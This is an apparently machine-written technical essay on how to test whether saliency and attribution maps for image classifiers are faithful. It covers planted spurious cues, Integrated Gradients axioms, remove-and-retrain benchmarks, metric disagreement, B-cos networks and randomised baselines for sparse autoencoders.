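Then the developer adds the tag to photographs that lack it. Suppose the classifier doesn't call any of 400 such photographs "horse", but adding the tag changes its answer to "horse" for 360 of them. The spurious score is then 0.90. The developer should also test a patch of the same size with different lettering, because any unusual patch might confuse the classifier. If that patch changes only 12 answers, or 3 per cent, the tag itself is responsible. The developer can also remove the tag from horse photographs and check whether the classifier stops calling them "horse".

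Comparing two versions of the same photograph is a better test of what a model relies on than comparing two groups of photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their neural network recognised horses better in pictures with hurdles, but its heat maps marked the horse and rider. The horse often faces the camera in mid-jump in the hurdle pictures, so the hurdle isn't the only difference. Editing the hurdle out of a picture would show whether it affects the network's prediction.

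If the claim holds, the developer can remove the tags from the training photographs, or add them equally often to every class, and retrain. The same edits should then have almost no effect. The developer also needs to check the maps again, because this classifier used hurdles too and may depend on them more once the tag is useless. Accuracy on the original test photographs may fall, since a fifth of the horse photographs there still have the tag. The developer therefore needs to test the new model on photographs without tags.

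A suspicious map doesn't justify discarding a model before running this test. In the experiment with dogs, maps of normal models matched the tag about as well as maps of faulty ones. Suppressor variables can also get high scores, because the model uses them to cancel noise.

A map that shows nothing wrong is even weaker evidence. The photograph may not contain the cue the model relies on, or the cue may be a blur or a shift in contrast that has no particular location. The method may also have reproduced the horse from the image, regardless of what the model computed. Even a careful series of edits can rule out only the cues that someone thought to edit.

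To find cues that nobody has thought of, the developer has to test the model on images from elsewhere, such as another hospital, where accidental links between tags, scanners and diagnoses may no longer hold. Heat maps might help flag individual errors there, but the model's own confidence is a simpler warning sign. According to *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, no earlier study had tested whether explanations flag errors better than confidence does when a model is used at a new hospital.

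## Can attribution methods be designed to pass explicit tests?

Researchers could confirm that the photographer's tag was a real fault because they could predict what would happen if they edited it out. Someone designing an attribution method can likewise write down, before building it, a result that would count against it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that too few researchers did so. They partly blame the appeal of pictures, which can give people a strong feeling of understanding the network whether or not the pictures are accurate. They advise people to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

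Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a vague claim step by step, using neurons that respond to one kind of feature. The same steps work for a heat map:

| Strength | Claim about a horse classifier's heat maps |
|---|---|
| Very weak | The map shows what the network looks at. |
| Weak | The map highlights the horse. |
| Average | Covering the highlighted pixels lowers the "horse" score. |
| Strong | Covering them lowers the score more than covering as many pixels chosen by an edge detector does, and higher-scoring regions cause larger drops. |

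Nobody could say what would refute the very weak claim. The weak claim can be false, but an edge detector would satisfy it. The strong claim includes a comparison in which the method could do worse.

### Starting from axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their requirements first and derived Integrated Gradients from them. They distrusted experiments because they couldn't tell whether a bad result came from the altered image, the network or the attribution method. An axiom avoids this problem, since one can prove that a method satisfies it for every network.

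"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proposes two axioms for attribution methods. The first, sensitivity, requires that if an image and a baseline differ in only one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The gradient violates this axiom where the output has levelled off, because the gradient is zero there. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation avoid this problem by comparing the image with a baseline, but they violate the second axiom, implementation invariance, which requires identical scores for any two networks that give the same output for every input.

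For example, these two networks agree for all non-negative inputs:

$$f_A = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1), \qquad f_B = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - x_2\big)$$

$f_A$ and $f_B$ both output 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0). DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies the contributions entering each unit by the ratio of the unit's output change to its input change. In $f_A$, the sum entering the ReLU rises by 2 and the output by 1, so the rule halves both contributions. In $f_B$, the inner ReLU turns a rise of 3 into a rise of 2, and the outer ReLU leaves the contributions unchanged.

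| Method | Scores for $f_A$ | Scores for $f_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

Sundararajan and colleagues say such failures occur because the chain rule doesn't hold for differences. But the formula they print does hold, because the intermediate differences cancel. The failures arise when a unit combines several inputs, as the outer ReLU does here.

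Leavitt and Morcos describe implementation invariance differently, as requiring the same maps from any two networks that behave identically across a dataset. This is too strong a requirement. If every horse photograph in the dataset had a tag and no other photograph did, a network that recognised horses and one that recognised tags could agree on every image. Their heat maps should still differ, because a developer wants to know whether a network is recognising the horse or the tag.

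The two axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues don't rule out much by themselves. A method that divides the change in output from the baseline equally among all the pixels satisfies both axioms, and its scores add up to that change, but every map it produces is a uniform grey. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, also warn that a uniform map can satisfy several proposed axioms.

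Sundararajan and colleagues exclude the uniform map with another axiom, which requires a score of zero for any input that the function doesn't depend on. The only methods that satisfy this axiom as well as completeness, linearity and implementation invariance are those that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the image, or average the results of several such paths. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

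Averaging over several paths can satisfy the same axioms as Integrated Gradients but give different scores. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the scores (1, 0) because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line between them. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can change, gives (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these results is somewhat subjective. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, so satisfying more axioms doesn't necessarily make a map more useful.

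### Adding a constant to the input

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) proposes another axiom, input invariance. If we add the same constant to every image and adjust the network so that its outputs don't change, the heat map shouldn't change either.

The two-input model $3x_1 + x_2$ outputs 8 for the input (1, 5). If a developer adds 2 to each input, the model must subtract 8 to keep the same output, since 3 × 3 + 7 − 8 = 8.

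| Method | Original input (1, 5) | Shifted input (3, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 5) | (9, 7) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 5) | (9, 7) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline moved to (2, 2) | – | (3, 5) |

With a fixed baseline, the shift reverses the ranking of the two inputs. The paper used MNIST digits to show that someone could exploit this kind of weakness to produce a misleading map.

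A defender of Integrated Gradients can reply that the baseline must change with the encoding. If black was 0 before the shift, it is 2 afterwards, so a baseline of 0 no longer represents the absence of evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero. This check would reveal the mistake, because the shifted model outputs −8 at (0, 0). *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* itself reports that whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on the reference point and the transformation.

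I find this reply convincing for Integrated Gradients, provided that the user knows how the software encodes an image.

Gradient times input has no adjustable baseline, because its formula fixes the baseline at zero. The paper suggests normalising the data first, which helps some methods handle a constant shift but doesn't guarantee reliable scores under every transformation.

### Letting the classes compete

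Gradient times input also left the bird visible after randomisation. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Arushi Gupta and Sanjeev Arora tried to modify it so that it would pass. Their method computes a gradient-times-input map for every class. It keeps a pixel's positive score for the chosen class only if no other class has a higher score there, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. It sets all other pixels to zero.

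In this invented example, the network predicts "cat":

| Pixel | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Horse" | "Cat" map after competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| E | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Pixels B and C contribute equally to the "cat" logit. B's score is slightly higher for "dog" than for "cat", and C's is slightly lower, so the competitive map sets B's score to zero and keeps C's full score. Subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map would instead give both pixels scores close to zero. The scores in the competitive map also no longer add up to the logit.

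Gupta and Arora expect the map of a randomised network to be almost blank, because each of the $k$ classes is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel. They put the chance that a pixel becomes zero at $1 - 1/k$. But a class can win with either the highest positive or the lowest negative score, so about twice as many pixels survive. If the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the surviving share is

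$$\frac{2}{k}\left(1 - 2^{-k}\right)$$

This is 0.2 per cent for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 20 per cent for ten digits and 75 per cent for two classes. After randomisation, the map for a classifier that only separates healthy from diseased tissue could therefore still show most of the X-ray.

In a trained network, the winning scores are less arbitrary. For a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the image by $\lambda$ multiplies the logit by $\lambda$ as well. Differentiating $S_c(\lambda x) = \lambda S_c(x)$ at $\lambda = 1$ gives

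$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = S_c(x)$$

Each class's scores therefore add up to its logit. Gupta and Arora found that the predicted class's logit is often two to four times as large as the others, which helps that class win pixels.

Randomising any layer of VGG-19, including the last one alone, made the method's map almost blank. On MNIST, the digit disappeared from the map of an AlexNet trained on shuffled labels. Both results are presented as pictures, without a similarity measure.

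Passing these tests doesn't show that the surviving pixels mattered to the trained network. Gupta and Arora neither covered those pixels nor planted a cue for the method to find. The competition rule alone explains much of the blankness of the maps from a randomised 1,000-class network. A harder test would be to map the class that the randomised network ranks first, since that class also has an unusually large logit.

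### Removing pixels and retraining

An occlusion test can also serve as the requirement that a method has to meet. A deletion curve plots the class score as more and more of the highest-ranked pixels disappear. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and adds them back. A good ranking should make the score fall quickly in the first case and rise quickly in the second. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ deletions, a common summary of the deletion curve is

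$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

averaged over many images. A score that goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.3 gives 0.33, whereas one that goes from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.3 gives 0.23.

Part of the fall in accuracy may occur, as in any occlusion test, because the altered images look unfamiliar to the network. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) control for this by removing the pixels the map ranks highest from both the training and test images, then training a new network from scratch. They call the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". If the map ranked the informative pixels highest, the new network should be much less accurate.

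Retraining greatly affects accuracy on modified images. A ResNet-50 reached 76.68 per cent accuracy on intact ImageNet images, but only 0.5 per cent when Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of each image with the average colour. A network trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

They then tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, training five networks for each setting. Removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. These methods also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, but VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the maps before averaging them did far better than random removal.

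ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the images, which can differ from what the original network used. For example, if a map for the horse classifier correctly marked the photographer's tag, the experimenters would remove the tag. A network retrained without the tag could learn to recognise horses instead and stay accurate, so ROAR would give the correct map a poor score.

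The artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to validate ROAR has the same ambiguity. It has 16 inputs, of which only four contain the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label is the sign of $z$, and $a$ is zero for the other 12 inputs. Hooker and colleagues treat a ranking that puts those 12 first as the worst possible one. As they remove these inputs, accuracy drops quickly without retraining, but with retraining, as in ROAR, it stays high until all 12 are gone. The 12 inputs are suppressor variables, because they also measure the shared noise $\eta$ and the original model can use them to cancel the noise in the other four. Both results are therefore correct, since the original model needs the 12 inputs but a new model can do without them.

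Retraining also introduces new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a map marks a bird precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognize.

Smooth maps may also have an unfair advantage. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduces a method that did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR. Smoothing the method's maps made the two results similar, even though smoothing adds no information about the network.

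This bias complicates the comparison with axioms. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that Integrated Gradients did poorly on ROAR although it satisfies the completeness and sensitivity axioms. Satisfying axioms therefore doesn't guarantee a good ROAR score, but the speckle in Integrated Gradients maps may account for part of the poor result.

### Do removal tests agree with each other?

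Tomsett and colleagues checked whether removal tests without retraining give consistent results. They used one convolutional network with 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector. In the first test, they removed the highest-ranked pixels first. In the second, they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should lower the network's output slowly if the map is good. In the third, they changed single pixels and correlated the change in output with each pixel's attribution score.

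Changing the order in which pixels were removed reversed the ranking of the methods. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on whether they were replaced with the average colour or random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a form of relevance propagation, did best, and gradient times input came last.

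Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector succeeds because it gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, where removing pixels destroys little information. The test therefore rewards a map computed without using the network.

They also measured whether each test ranked the methods in the same order from image to image. Krippendorff's $\alpha$ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. These are the values for the four attribution methods, with 100 pixels removed in the first two tests:

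| Test | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Lowest-ranked pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to only 0.48. When agreement is this low, an average over 10,000 images is a poor guide to which map to trust for the next image. The test may be noisy, or one method may really be better for frogs and another for trucks. Tomsett and colleagues stress that their results come from a single model and recommend that developers use several measures. They did not test ROAR, which can't score individual maps.

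### Building the explanation into the network

A different approach is to change the network so that a simple attribution method works well on it. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace the weighted sum in every unit. An ordinary unit computes $w^\top x$, which depends on the lengths of the weight vector and the input as well as the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 and penalises a poor match:

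$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}$$

For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. With $B = 2$ and weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the input, the unit outputs 5, the largest value possible. With weights (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, compared with 3 for an ordinary unit. A larger $B$ further reduces the output for poorly matched weights.

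Training raises the correct class's logit. A unit can only reach its maximum if its weights match its input, so training also pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class.

For any given image, the cosine factors are just numbers, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix $W(x)$ for the whole network, and the heat map for class $c$ is

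$$E_c(x) = [W(x)]_c \odot x$$

where $[W(x)]_c$ is the row for that class. The scores add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the image. Gradient times input has the same property in a ReLU network without biases, yet its maps are often hard to read. What B-cos training adds is the match between the weights and the patterns in the image.

Böhle and colleagues also represent each pixel by its red, green and blue values and one minus each of these. A black pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so multiplying by the input no longer forces its score to zero.

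The heat map accurately records the calculation for this image, but it doesn't show what would happen if the image changed. In the example with weights (1, 0), the input (3, 4) gets the scores (1.8, 0). Although the second value's score is zero, reducing that value from 4 to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3.

Böhle and colleagues report that B-cos versions of VGG, ResNet, Inception and DenseNet networks performed similarly to the originals on ImageNet. The first version removed batch normalisation and used two weight vectors for each unit, which increases the computation needed to run the network. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), Böhle, Singh and colleagues added normalisation layers that introduce no bias terms and extended the design to vision transformers. Their best models exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet.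 Their transformer maps, unlike those from attention rollout, depend on the chosen class and include every layer.

In both papers, the B-cos maps did better than other attribution methods on quantitative tests. But like adversarial training, this approach produces a different network, so its maps can't explain a network already in use.

### When passing the test becomes the goal

A method can pass a test for reasons unrelated to explaining the network. For example, fresh noise passes a randomisation test that uses SSIM, and smoothing improves a ROAR score. Leavitt and Morcos note that some researchers found faults in older methods and designed new ones to avoid them, and others then found serious faults in the new methods.

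Trying many variants makes it more likely that a useless one will pass a test by luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 useless variants, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. If the developer then applies a second, independent test with the same 5 per cent pass rate once to a variant that passed, the chance that a useless variant passes both tests falls to about 3 per cent.

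In practice, tests are rarely independent, so the final test should have a different weakness from the one used to choose the method. A developer who wants to find spurious cues in X-rays could choose a method using a planted watermark and reserve a planted change in brightness for the final test. The developer should also try the method on a network that ignores the watermark, since a method that highlights every conspicuous mark would pass the watermark test. An occlusion test would add little if the developer had already used occlusion to tune the method.

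Readers can judge such a test only if they know how the researchers computed the map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attribution methods. They base their survey on five choices that a method makes, often without the user noticing:

| Choice | What a study needs to state |
|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent |
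| Reference | What the method compares the image with |
| Path | How the method gets from the reference to the image |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered images count as close to the original |
| Conservation rule | What quantity the method passes back through the network |

A study that uses Integrated Gradients would have to report the baseline, because the choice of baseline can reverse a ranking, as the constant shift did. Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two conflicting maps is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. That is true of the two answers for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, but not of a map that highlights pixels disconnected from the logit. A study can report every choice and still present an unfaithful map, so the checklist complements the tests but can't replace them.

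The comparison with a random network also applies to newer tools, such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers then name each feature after the texts that activate it. A feature that responds to one word may look meaningful even in a model with random weights, because different words enter the model as different lists of numbers. To test for this, researchers can train a second autoencoder on a randomised copy of the model and have the same judges rate both sets of features. If the ratings are similar, they aren't evidence of what the model learned. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that newer methods based on interventions come closer to the standard of Leavitt and Morcos, but that a falsifiable claim about a fault still needs predictable effects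 and clear criteria for failure.
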